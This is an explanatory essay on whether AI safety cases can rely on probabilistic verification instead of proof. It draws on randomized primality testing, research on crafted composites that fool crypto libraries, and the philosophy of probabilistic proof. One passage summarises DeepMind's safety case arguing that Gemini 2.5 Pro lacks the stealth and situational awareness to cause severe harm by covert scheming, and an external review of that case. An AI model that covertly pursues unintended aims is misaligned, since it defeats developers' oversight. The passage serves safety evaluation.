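# Should AI safety cases accept probabilistic verification in place of proof?

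## Safety cases and the kinds of evidence they can rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the United Kingdom, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must submit one to their regulator, and since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to write them too. A little of the evidence may be mathematical proof, but more often it is a set of tests that found no failure, an estimate, or an engineer's signed opinion, each of which leaves some chance that the conclusion is wrong. Can such evidence replace proof in a safety case? Mathematicians and philosophers have debated a simpler version of this question, which is whether anyone knows that a number is prime when the only evidence is a randomized test with a tiny, known probability of error.

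### A small example

In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) works through a short safety case from C. Michael Holloway, who writes about how to present such arguments. The top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe. It is supported by smaller claims that the engineers have found all three hazards and that the system deals with each one.

The evidence differs from claim to claim. The engineers support their claim to have eliminated the first hazard with formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a written specification. The second hazard could be catastrophic, and they can only make it rare. They claim that it occurs with a probability of at most one in a million per year, and they support this with a fault tree analysis, which works backward from the accident to the combinations of events, usually component failures, that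 would cause it. They also provide records to show that they built the software to a high "integrity level", a grade of rigor that industry standards define. The claim that there are only three hazards rests on a document describing how the engineers looked for hazards and on the reviewers' judgment that they looked well enough, not on proof or calculation.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual names for the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some object, evidence is an artifact that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule for inferring a claim from evidence or from smaller claims. Many cases also record "defeaters", which are doubts that would undo a claim if they proved correct. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026)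 includes a trial case for an AI coding agent that lists defeaters beside the claims they threaten. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly tells its inspectors, in the guide *Safety cases*, that an adequate case from a nuclear operator should include a clear account of its own weaknesses.

Rushby is interested in Holloway's example because a computer can check the top level of its argument. Once the engineers have agreed that handling every hazard is enough, the step from "there are these three hazards, and the system handles each" to "the system is safe" is simple logic, and an automated theorem prover confirms it in seconds. The prover also lists every document whose adequacy somebody had to vouch for. So a safety case can be a valid deduction overall and still depend on a fault tree and the judgment of the few people who signed off on the documents.

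### From Windscale to frontier AI

In 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire. Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, and a licensing scheme that required operators to produce a safety case. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found that nuclear power was the first to adopt safety cases, with the 1965 Act. Others followed, often after disasters of their own. The offshore oil industry got its formal requirement after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Older rules had prescribed technical measures one by one, but under the new approach the regulator set a goal and left the operator to show how it had met it. British law doesn't require operators to eliminate risk, only to reduce it until any further reduction would cost grossly more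 than it is worth. This principle is called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

The safety benefit of safety cases is less certain than their long record suggests. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation by safety case works better than regulation without it. They point out that the airborne side of civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate and does not require safety cases. They also cite the official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which seriously criticized how engineers had built the aircraft's safety case and how others had assessed it.

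The idea of safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the interest to two papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, which borrowed the method explicitly because safety-critical industries already used it. The UK's AI Security Institute began a research program on safety cases that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules, including a 2025 European Commission text, require companies to explain their decisions to deploy. OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational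 north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release", where "proof" almost certainly does not mean mathematical proof.

DeepMind has published a case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two branches. The first is that a scheming model would need two things to cause such harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, roughly a grasp of what it is and where it is running. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of the two, based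 on tests on stand-in tasks. If both branches hold, the top claim follows deductively. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a six-person outside review, found reasons to doubt the first branch. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth, which suggests that severe harm may not require it.

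### A failure rate and a degree of confidence

Safety cases involve two kinds of probability that are easy to confuse. The first is part of a claim about the system, such as "This hazard occurs with a probability of at most one in a million per year." That claim is either true or false. The second is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the claim is true. Here, "confidence" always means the second.

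*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow. If one in twenty of the forecaster's past predictions of sun were wrong, a listener can be 95 percent confident in this one. The 95 percent describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather. The analogy works even better if the forecast includes a number. An excellent forecaster and someone guessing could both say "There is a 30 percent chance of rain," so the 30 percent doesn't show how reliable the forecast is.

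A developer can trade the one against the other. Barrett and colleagues contrast a very strong claim, that a system poses no cyber risk whatever, with a weaker one, that the probability of losses above some sum is no more than some percentage. The weaker claim is easier to be confident in. Neither number means much without its partner, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose an engineer is 95 percent confident that the catastrophic hazard has a yearly probability of one in a million, and thinks that if this is wrong the true figure is one in a hundred. The chance of the accident next year, all told, is then about 0.05 × 0.01, or one in two thousand. That is some five hundred times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. (How to work out confidence for a whole case with many parts is a harder problem.)

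The two numbers reflect an older distinction between uncertainty in the world, which statisticians call aleatory, and uncertainty about the world, which they call epistemic. Before a coin is tossed, the uncertainty is aleatory because nobody can practically find out how it will land. Once it has landed under somebody's hand, the result is fixed and the onlookers' uncertainty is epistemic. More study can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the aleatory uncertainty of a toss stays the same unless someone changes the coin.

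Software involves both uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in what we know, which confuses people because a program with a fault fails every time the right circumstances come up. Rushby explains that the probability belongs to the circumstances. Some faults need only ordinary input and others need a rare combination, so the program's failure rate is the rate at which circumstances that trigger its faults occur. But the program may also have no faults at all, and the statistician Bev Littlewood proposed giving a probability to that. This probability can only measure how far someone trusts the checking, because the program either has a fault or does not.

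The two distinctions do not match exactly. A company will release a particular model into a particular setting only once. If it puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent, that figure cannot describe how often catastrophes occur over a long run of identical releases, and it may be hard to say whether the 1 percent comes from randomness in the world or from the company's ignorance.

### Proofs, randomized algorithms and tests

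A deductive proof is a finite chain of statements, each either a premise or a consequence of earlier ones by a rule that never leads from truth to falsehood. If the premises are true, the conclusion is true with no margin of error. Proofs on paper also leave out steps that the writer finds obvious, and those steps are sometimes wrong.

In a machine-checked proof, someone (or, increasingly, an AI system) writes out every step in a formal language and a program confirms each one, which can catch errors that human readers miss. Rushby, who has spent a career on such work, says he has repeatedly been humbled when the theorem prover found flaws in arguments he had thought "cast iron, or obvious". The check establishes that one exact formal statement follows from certain exact axioms. People still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended and, when it concerns a machine, whether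 the axioms describe the actual machine.

A randomized algorithm makes some of its choices by random draw and may return a wrong answer. The standard example is the Miller–Rabin test for primality. A prime always passes. A composite number, one with smaller factors, passes a single round with a probability of at most one in four, so it survives ten independent rounds less than once in a million attempts. This bound is a worst-case guarantee that holds for every composite number, because the chance lies in the algorithm's random draws and not in the number. A run that supports a mathematical statement in this way is called a probabilistic proof, though some authors prefer "randomized argument". It shows how rarely the procedure would let a composite number through, which is different from the probability that the number being tested is composite.

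In a statistical test, the randomness comes from which cases the tester draws. The tester tries the system on a sample from a population of uses and infers how it would behave in the uses nobody tried. If a system failed more than once in ten thousand uses, 30,000 independent trials would all succeed less than 5 percent of the time, so a run without failures is evidence that the true rate is lower. Rushby estimates that testing can feasibly measure software failure rates down to about one in ten thousand demands. Even this requires each test case to be drawn with exactly the probability it has in real operation. The result is a failure rate for that population of uses, so it gives no protection against someone who deliberately searches for an input that makes the system fail.

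### A prime number and a deployed model

Somebody may have a result that is very probably right, and may want to act on it, whether the result is that a 400-digit number is prime or that a model will not cause serious harm in a particular deployment.

A safety claim about an AI model is less precise and less stable than a claim that a number is prime. Mathematicians agree on what "prime" means, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that DeepMind's case for Gemini does not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above a billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees. A prime number also stays prime, whereas a model's behavior, as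 Lee and colleagues stress, varies with prompts and further training, and a supplier may update the model without telling the company whose safety case depends on it.

A mathematician's standard of proof might be too strict for the second sentence. No nuclear plant has ever met it. As Feakins and colleagues observe, some risk of a radiological spill always remains, however small, and a regulator who insisted on proof that no harm could occur would have to shut every plant in the country. A claim that a hazard is rare also doesn't require proof that the hazard is impossible.

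Requiring proof might also be too lax. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but the operator of a plant also needs those assumptions to be true. Rushby notes that many fault-tolerant systems, which are built to keep working when parts break, fail because a part breaks in a way the designers had not assumed. Such a system can fail even when the proof that it tolerates the assumed faults is correct.

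Mathematical proof may also be a standard made for a different purpose. A proved theorem needs no upkeep, whereas ONR expects an operator to revise its safety case throughout a plant's life, including decommissioning. Safety cases and proofs can also rest on different kinds of reasons. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only one step among many. On that view, how developers built a model is part of the evidence that it is safe, while how a mathematician found a number has no bearing on whether it is prime.

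## How a randomized primality test works and when its error bound fails

Cryptographic software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long. It usually finds them by testing random odd numbers until one passes. Dividing a candidate of that size by every number from 2 up to its square root would take longer than the age of the universe, so programs use a faster test, most often Miller–Rabin. Michael Rabin published it in 1980, adding random choices to an earlier method by Gary Miller.

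### One round, worked by hand

The test uses arithmetic modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. For example, 2,209 is 220 modulo 221, because 2,209 = 9 × 221 + 220. The remainder n − 1 behaves like −1, since its square leaves a remainder of 1, so we can write it as −1 for convenience.

The test relies on two facts about odd primes. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime and a is not a multiple of n, then aⁿ⁻¹ is 1 modulo n. The only square roots of 1 modulo a prime n are 1 and −1, because if x² is 1 modulo n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Modulo a composite number, 1 can have other square roots.

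One round on an odd number n goes like this:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2ˢ × d, with d odd.
2. Pick a base a at random from the numbers below n.
3. Compute aᵈ modulo n. If the answer is 1 or −1, n passes the round.
4. Otherwise square the answer, and go on squaring, up to s − 1 times in all. If −1 turns up, n passes.
5. If −1 never turns up, n is composite, and the base a is a "witness" to this.

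A prime n always passes. Squaring the last number in the sequence gives aⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 modulo n when n is prime, so the sequence reaches 1 by that step at the latest. If the sequence does not start at 1, the number just before the first 1 is a square root of 1 other than 1 itself, and modulo a prime the only such root is −1.

For n = 221, n − 1 is 220 = 4 × 55, so d is 55 and the test allows one squaring. With base 174, 174⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 47 modulo 221. Squaring 47 gives 2,209, which leaves 220, or −1, so 221 passes even though it is 13 × 17. With base 137, 137⁵⁵ leaves 188, and 188² leaves 205. Neither is −1, so 221 is certainly composite, although the calculation does not reveal its factors.

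Base 174 fails to show that 221 is composite because of a coincidence between the factors of 221, which are 13 and 17. A number is −1 modulo 221 only if it is −1 modulo both factors. The test's first result for base 174 is 47, which is 8 modulo 13 and 13 modulo 17, and both of these square to −1. Base 137 gives 188, which is 1 modulo 17 and stays 1 however often it is squared, while modulo 13 it is 6 and then 10, so neither result is −1 modulo 221. Only six of the 220 possible bases fail to show that 221 is composite: 1, 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220. Two of these, 1 and 220, are 1 and −1 modulo 221, and the bases 1 and −1 let any odd number pass.

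### A floor under the detection probability

A random base therefore shows that 221 is composite about 97 percent of the time. Other composite numbers are harder to detect. Louis Monier and Rabin proved that for every odd composite number above 9, at least three quarters of the bases are witnesses, so the number passes with at most one base in four. Some composites come very close to that limit, so nobody can improve the theorem by much.

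Proving that at least half of the bases expose a composite n is easier than proving that at least three quarters do. The bases that share no factor with n form a group under multiplication, and when n is composite, all the bases that fail to expose it lie inside a smaller group within that one. The smaller group's size must divide the larger one's, so it contains at most half of the bases. Lowering that bound to a quarter requires a more careful count.

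If someone draws k bases independently at random, a composite number passes every round with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. For forty rounds, this bound is 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴, a common target in cryptography.

The theorem matters because it guarantees a minimum probability of detection. The simpler Fermat test, which only checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ is 1, has no such guarantee. Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561, pass it for every base with which they share no factor. When all of a Carmichael number's factors are large, it shares no factor with almost any base, so a thousand rounds may reveal no more than one round would. Most tests outside mathematics are closer to Fermat's in lacking a proven minimum. A fault in an ordinary program might show up on only one input in a trillion, and no theorem rules that out.

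### From the test to the number

The 4⁻ᵏ bound applies to P(pass | composite), the probability that a composite number passes. Once a number has passed, the tester needs P(composite | pass), the probability that it is composite, which also depends on how common primes are among the numbers it was drawn from.

Around 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits, about one number in 710 is prime, and so about one odd number in 355. Before any testing, the odds are 354 to 1 that a random odd number of this size is composite. If the number passes k rounds, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability that a composite would pass, divided by the probability that a prime would. A prime always passes and a composite passes with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ, so the odds that the number is composite are now at most 354 × 4⁻ᵏ to 1.

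| Rounds passed | Chance that a composite would pass, at most | Chance that this number is composite, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 99 percent |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 85 percent |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in 3,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 3.4 × 10²¹ |

After forty rounds the difference between the columns has no practical importance. After one round it is the difference between 25 percent and 99.

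Even careful writers confuse the two probabilities. In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, the philosopher Hamami explains the test with an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. If k balls drawn with replacement are all white, the urn is very probably all white. Hamami puts the chance that a verdict of "prime" is wrong below 4⁻ᵏ, but that bound does not follow. Suppose the urn came from a warehouse of 355, only one of them all white. A single draw from each urn could produce a white ball from nearly 90 of the others, so one white ball would be poor evidence. Programmers have made the same mistake. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018), a study of primality testing in widely used software, quotes Java's documentation, according to which a number that passes is prime with a probability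 above 1 − 1/2ᶜ, where the user picks c. No test can guarantee this without some assumption about where the number came from.

The table's last column also exaggerates the danger for random numbers, because it treats every composite as if it were one of the hardest to expose, and very few are. In 1993, Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance worked out how often a random number that passes is composite. For 1,024-bit numbers and three rounds, their formula gives less than 2⁻⁸⁹, compared with 85 percent in the table. This average-case guarantee holds only for numbers drawn at random from the stated range. The Monier–Rabin bound for three rounds is only 1 in 64, but it is a worst-case guarantee, so it covers even a number chosen for its ability to pass.

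When a stranger supplies the number, nobody knows how likely it was to be prime before the test. If the stranger sends only composites, every number that passes will be composite, however many rounds the test has. The worst-case bound still limits how often this happens. Each composite passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, so the probability that at least one of m attempts succeeds is at most m × 4⁻ᵏ. For a number that nobody drew at random, such as (2³⁵³⁹ + 1)/3, the starting probability can only express how strongly someone expects it to be prime, so the probability calculated after the test is also a degree of belief.

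### Why software rarely proves primality

Mathematicians have several ways to prove that a number is prime, so a probabilistic test is not the only option. In 2004 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the AKS test, which is always right. Its running time grows only as a power of the number of digits, but it is slow in practice.

Another way is to find a certificate, a short record that anyone can check. The oldest kind consists of a base a and the prime factors of n − 1. The checker confirms that a^(n−1) is 1 modulo n, and that a^((n−1)/q) is not 1 modulo n for any of those prime factors q. Such a base exists only if n is prime. Producing this certificate requires factoring n − 1, which may be impossible in practice when n is large. Elliptic-curve certificates avoid this step.

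Miller's original method used no random choices either. It tried every base up to a certain limit, and it proved primality only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis, then an open conjecture about how primes are distributed, was true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Miller's test now proves primality without relying on a conjecture. In a later, sharper version, the limit on the bases is 2(ln n)², so a 1,024-bit number needs about a million rounds instead of forty.

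Software still uses random tests mainly because they are faster than proofs. Davenport's *Primality Testing Revisited* compares early timings for (2³⁵³⁹ + 1)/3, a prime with 1,065 digits. François Morain's elliptic curve proof took 319 days of computing on Sun 3 workstations, while ten rounds of Rabin's test took 27 minutes on an IBM machine. The machines were different and both are now obsolete, but in 2018 Albrecht and colleagues still wrote that deterministic tests tend to be slow and see little practical use.

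Randomized tests are useful even to people who insist on proofs. The Top 5000 Primes, a public list, accepts only proven primes, but its maintainers cannot recheck every kind of proof, so they run a quick probable-prime test on submissions. One entry, The Top 5000 Primes' *Composite* (2026), is for a 1,055,878-digit number that was submitted in July 2026 and is now listed as composite.

### Numbers chosen to pass

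Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The parties start from public numbers, including a large prime p and often a second prime q that divides p − 1. These numbers often come from someone else, such as a server or a published standard. If q looks prime but is a product of smaller factors, an eavesdropper can attack the key one factor at a time, and whoever supplied the numbers can later claim it was an honest mistake. In 2016 the maintainers of socat, a data-transfer tool popular with security professionals, replaced one of its built-in numbers because it "was not prime", and they could not rule out that someone had planted it.

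Albrecht and colleagues examined how well existing software withstands composite numbers deliberately chosen to pass as prime. They read the source code of fourteen libraries, worked out how each one chose its bases and its number of rounds, and constructed composites to exploit those choices. The table gives some of their results, where t is the number of rounds.

| Library (2018 version) | How it chose its bases | Documented chance of error | Chance that a constructed composite passed |
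|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | at random, with only 2 rounds for large numbers | below 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1 in 16 |
| GNU GMP | from a generator restarted in the same state each time | 4⁻ᵗ | certain, up to 15 rounds |
| Mini-GMP | from a fixed formula | 4⁻ᵗ | certain, up to 101 rounds |
| LibTomMath | in order from a fixed list of 256 primes | 4⁻ᵗ | certain |
| JSBN | at random from the primes below 1,000 | below 2⁻ᵗ | certain |

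OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source cryptographic library, chose its bases properly, with a strong random generator, but it ran too few rounds on numbers from untrusted sources. Its developers had taken the round counts from a standard handbook, whose figures rest on the average-case result for random numbers. Large random composites hardly ever pass, so fewer rounds are needed for larger numbers, from 27 below 150 bits to two from 1,300 bits up. This is correct for the primes that OpenSSL generates itself. For a 2,048-bit number from an untrusted source, two rounds guarantee only that a composite passes with probability at most 4⁻², or 1 in 16, and Albrecht and colleagues found composites that reach this limit. The Monier–Rabin bound therefore held exactly, but the documented error figure applied only to random numbers. The researchers found no warning of this in the documentation.

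A 1 in 16 chance of accepting a bad number is worse than it sounds if the program silently rejects bad numbers and lets the sender try again. With eleven attempts, the sender has better than even odds of getting at least one through. If the test ran forty rounds, the sender would need roughly 10²⁴ attempts for the same odds.

GNU GMP, an arithmetic library that much mathematical software relies on, failed differently. Its random number generator started in the same state at every call, so the bases depended only on the number under test and the count of rounds, and anyone could work them out in advance. A given number therefore always got the same result, and 4⁻¹⁵ indicated how long an attacker would have to search for a composite that passes, instead of the probability of error. Albrecht and colleagues searched with 872 processor cores for about 34,000 core-hours and found a 1,024-bit composite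 that passed 15 rounds, the low end of the 15 to 50 that the documentation recommended. The same composite would pass those rounds on every computer running that version of the library.

Fixed lists of bases are weaker still, because a single composite can pass the test for every base on the list. Even the maximum number of rounds the library allows will not detect such a composite. The JavaScript library JSBN chose its bases at random, but from only 168 primes, few enough that one composite can pass for all of them.

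Mathematicians had known for decades that using fixed bases was dangerous. Axiom, a computer algebra system, used the ten primes from 3 to 31 as its bases, and by the usual calculation ten rounds should err less than once in a million times. Davenport describes a 29-digit composite, found by Gerhard Jaeschke in 1991, that passed all ten. Davenport also noticed that the ten calculations together showed the number was composite, because they contained four different square roots of −1 modulo the number, and a prime can have only two. Axiom missed this because it never compared the rounds.

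Each additional fixed base also catches a smaller share of the remaining composites. Pomerance, John Selfridge and Samuel Wagstaff counted 21,853 composites below 25 billion that pass the Fermat test with base 2. About 21 percent of these also pass with base 3, 53 percent of those that pass both also pass with base 5, and 70 percent of those that pass all three also pass with base 7. Composites that pass with several bases tend to pass with many others. Fresh random bases avoid this problem because the 4⁻ᵏ bound applies to each number separately.

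A composite that passes the test does not always let an attacker steal a key. OpenSSL accepted Diffie–Hellman numbers only if q was exactly (p − 1)/2, and Albrecht and colleagues could not construct a useful composite under that restriction. Botan was more exposed, even though it used random bases and its documentation clearly distinguished random numbers from possibly hostile ones. Its lighter check ran six rounds, so a bad q got through once in 4,096 attempts. Breaking the exchange then took about 2²⁸ steps, which is little work for a modern computer.

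The error bound in each case depends on what is chosen at random. OpenSSL's documented figure assumes that both the number and the bases are random. The Monier–Rabin bound requires only the bases to be random, so it holds whoever chooses the number. In GNU GMP's test, nothing was random once an attacker had settled on a number. Anyone who reads "the probability of error is below 2⁻⁸⁰" in a safety case should therefore ask who makes the random draw, and whether someone who wants the system to pass can predict it or choose the input. The same questions apply to a failure rate measured on ordinary prompts to an AI model.

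The theorem assumes truly random bases, which Davenport points out are hard to get in practice. Software instead uses generators whose output is supposed to be unpredictable. Even a well-designed test therefore relies on an assumption that the theorem does not cover, though it is a reasonable one for a good generator.

### Repairs, and a test without an error bound

Albrecht and colleagues told most of the developers what they had found before publishing. WolfSSL, which had reused LibTomMath's code, moved to unpredictable bases and stopped overriding the user's choice of rounds. Botan added rounds and a second type of test. Bouncy Castle, whose C# version had checked p with a single round, replaced the check with a list of approved numbers. LibTomMath's developers planned to drop their fixed list. OpenSSL's developers were already revising their code for another reason, but in 2018 the default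 was still weak against chosen numbers, and users had to request more rounds. GNU GMP made no change at the time but has used a stronger combination of tests since version 6.2.0.

That combination is the Baillie–PSW test, which Albrecht and colleagues recommended wherever possible. It runs one Miller–Rabin round with base 2 and one Lucas test. The Lucas test uses a sequence in which each term is computed from the two before it, as in the Fibonacci numbers. It checks whether n divides a particular term, which it would if n were prime. Many composites pass one of the two tests, but those that pass the first tend to be of a different type from those that pass the second. Since 1980, nobody has found a composite that passes both.

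Nobody has found a composite number that passes the Baillie–PSW test, or proved that none exists. Exhaustive searches have ruled out any below 2⁶⁴, so for numbers of up to 19 digits, passing the test amounts to a proof of primality. For larger numbers the evidence is indirect. Primo, a program that produces certificates of primality, uses Baillie–PSW for its intermediate steps, and a composite that passed would make the final certificate fail. Since this has never happened, Primo's author, Marcel Martin, estimates that there are no counterexamples below about 10,000 digits. Pomerance gave a heuristic argument in 1984 that there are probably infinitely many counterexamples, but it does not produce one. Baillie, Fiori and Wagstaff (2020) reviewed forty years of calculations, proposed a stricter version of the test and offered a reward for a composite that passes it. Epoch AI's *A Baillie–PSW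 Pseudoprime*, part of a collection of open mathematical problems, still lists finding a counterexample to the original test as unsolved.

Miller–Rabin has a proven bound on its error, and people can construct composite numbers whose chance of passing comes right up to that bound. Baillie–PSW has no such bound, because it makes no random choices that could give it a probability of error. The case for trusting it is a long record without failures and an informal reason to expect few. If somebody has privately found a counterexample, that number will pass every time, for everyone. It is therefore sensible to run both tests on an untrusted number, with enough random Miller–Rabin rounds that the Monier–Rabin bound would be adequate alone. Adding Baillie–PSW then takes little extra computation, and security doesn't depend on its having no counterexample.

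Designers can also remove the need for testing. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web traffic, permits only a few fixed Diffie–Hellman parameter sets, which experts can examine once, without time pressure.

When software accepts numbers from outside, the larger danger may be that it never tests them. In *Fooling primality tests on smartcards*, Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda (2020) tried composite parameters on nine smartcards from five major manufacturers. Eight of the cards ran no primality test on the parameters, and composites with no special construction were enough to recover private keys. The code responsible is often stored in read-only memory, where manufacturers cannot fix it on cards already in use.

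## Whether passing a randomized test gives knowledge

Suppose a mathematician runs the Miller–Rabin test on a 300-digit number with forty random bases, and the number passes every round. She has very good reason to believe that the number is prime, but does she know it? Mathematicians would readily use the number in a cipher, but they would refuse to publish its primality as a theorem. *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis 2002) quotes the mathematician David Harel, who wrote in 1989 that very probable answers will do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but apparently not for mathematical truth.

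The debate over this refusal is partly about which arguments mathematicians should accept in print and partly about what a single person can know. An argument can succeed on one question and fail on the other.

### Accepted proofs are not certain either

The philosopher Don Fallis has argued since 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs, meaning a reason based on truth and knowledge rather than taste or funding. For each goal that mathematicians might have, he asks whether it would rule out probabilistic proofs but allow the proofs they already accept. Those include proofs of thousands of pages, proofs that skip steps, and proofs that rely on a computer, such as the 1976 proof that four colors are enough for any map.

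Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, describes Fallis's original DNA example. A researcher wants to show that a network has no route that visits every point exactly once. She encodes the points and links as strands of DNA, mixes many copies in a test tube, and filters out every strand that has the wrong length or misses a point. Any strand that is left encodes such a route. If none is left, there is almost certainly no route, and she can make the remaining doubt as small as she likes by starting with more copies.

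Randomized tests don't give certainty, which is the obvious objection to them, but long proofs don't either. Journals sometimes withdraw theorems. Fifteen rounds of Miller–Rabin bring the error bound below one in a billion, and nobody would have put the chance of an invalid step in a ten-thousand-page proof that low. Any threshold of certainty will therefore exclude some accepted proofs or admit some probabilistic ones.

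Fallis presses the point by comparing Miller–Rabin with trial division, which divides n by every number up to its square root. Trial division gives a deductive proof, but it takes vastly more steps, and whoever carries them out may slip at any of them. The randomized test adds the risk of unlucky draws, but with enough rounds the total chance of a wrong verdict can still be lower than with trial division. The comparison is even more favorable than the number of steps suggests. If n is the product of two different primes, only one of the divisions can reveal it, and a single slip there makes n look prime. In Miller–Rabin, slips would have to spoil every round that drew a witness. (A bug in the arithmetic code could do that, but it could ruin trial division too.)

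The deterministic AKS test may be more reliable than either trial division or a randomized test. Fallis replies that trial division would still count as a proof, so reliability cannot be the standard mathematicians apply.

Proofs may be more reliable in the long run because other people can recheck them, but Fallis answers that people may look for a mistake and not find it. Two groups of topologists once proved results that contradicted each other, and nobody could find the error in either proof. Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-color theorem was accepted for eleven years. Someone who doubts the result of a primality test can run more rounds, and if the number is composite, she will very probably find out at once.

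A subtler goal is certainty provided that nobody has made a mistake. A correct deduction from true premises meets this goal, but a composite number can pass the Miller–Rabin primality test even when the test is run without error. According to Easwaran's summary, Fallis objects that published proofs rarely provide this certainty either, because they leave out steps. For example, Gödel's proof of his second incompleteness theorem needed a formal version of his proof of the first, but he gave only an informal one. Counting only invalid inferences as mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because a "proof" that goes straight from the axioms to a theorem they imply would then contain no mistakes.

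By 2002 Fallis allowed that some goals could explain why mathematicians accept proofs but not randomized tests. Mathematicians might want a method that guarantees the truth in principle, or they might want never to be wrong through bad luck alone. He finds these explanations unsatisfying because a guarantee that holds only in principle brings no actual benefit, and it is hard to see why an error from bad luck should be worse than an error from carelessness, especially if the randomized test errs less often overall.

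Fallis also considers a priori warrant, meaning justification that does not depend on experience. He argues that if long calculations qualify, even though they depend on paper, blackboards and computers keeping their contents intact, Miller–Rabin should as well. This is the least convincing of his replies, because paper only preserves the reasoning, whereas a random draw supplies something the reasoning needs.

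Outside pure mathematics, people may prefer a test to a proof. Fallis cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Fallis (2002), in *Response to "What Is the Goal of Proof?"*, adds that someone choosing primes for an encryption scheme may find the randomized test both easier and more reliable than a proof. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, instead conclude that mathematicians want more from a proof than reliability, since they accept enormous proofs that almost certainly contain errors but refuse a test that errs less often.

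Fallis (1998), in *Probabilistic proofs*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, pointed out that nobody knows how to compute the probability that a source of "random" numbers is random enough. So nobody can really compute a bound on the chance that a number is composite after it passes a randomized primality test. He still thought the test should count as a proof.

Easwaran replies that the relevant probability is the tester's own uncertainty, not a physical chance. Someone who picks bases using the last digits of her computer's clock has no reason to expect one base more than another, so she can rationally treat them as equally likely, even if a hidden bias makes false passes common. This argument supports her rationality, but her result could still be wrong. For example, someone who ran GNU GMP's test in 2018, unaware that its bases were predictable, could have accepted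 as prime a composite number that was certain to pass.

### Trusting the author's random choices

Easwaran concedes all of Fallis's points for the sake of argument and proposes another goal. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion by considering its steps alone, without trusting its author. (The word comes from Rabin, who suggested at a meeting in 2005 that probabilistic proofs are not transferable.)

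Suppose an author announces that n is prime and publishes the bases and calculations. A reader can check that none of the bases is a witness, but not that the author chose them at random, and without random choice the calculations give very little evidence that n is prime. For example, the composite number 221 passes with the bases 21, 47, 174 and 200. It would pass with four random bases less than once in a million attempts, but an author who searched for these four could publish them with correct calculations.

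Mathematicians could agree on a standard list of bases, such as successive digits of π. This may work when the claim is about a particular number that nobody was free to choose. But if the author can use any prime from a large set, she can search for a composite that passes the test for every base on the list. Albrecht and colleagues found such composites for the software libraries that used fixed bases. A primality certificate doesn't have this weakness. It is transferable even if a program found it by random search, because the person checking it doesn't need to know where it came from.

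Transferability benefits a community more than it benefits any one member. An author who drew the bases herself can be as confident as the mathematics allows, and Easwaran accepts that nontransferable proofs may give knowledge. But if every published argument is transferable, nobody has to take a colleague's word, and later mathematicians with stricter standards can find old mistakes.

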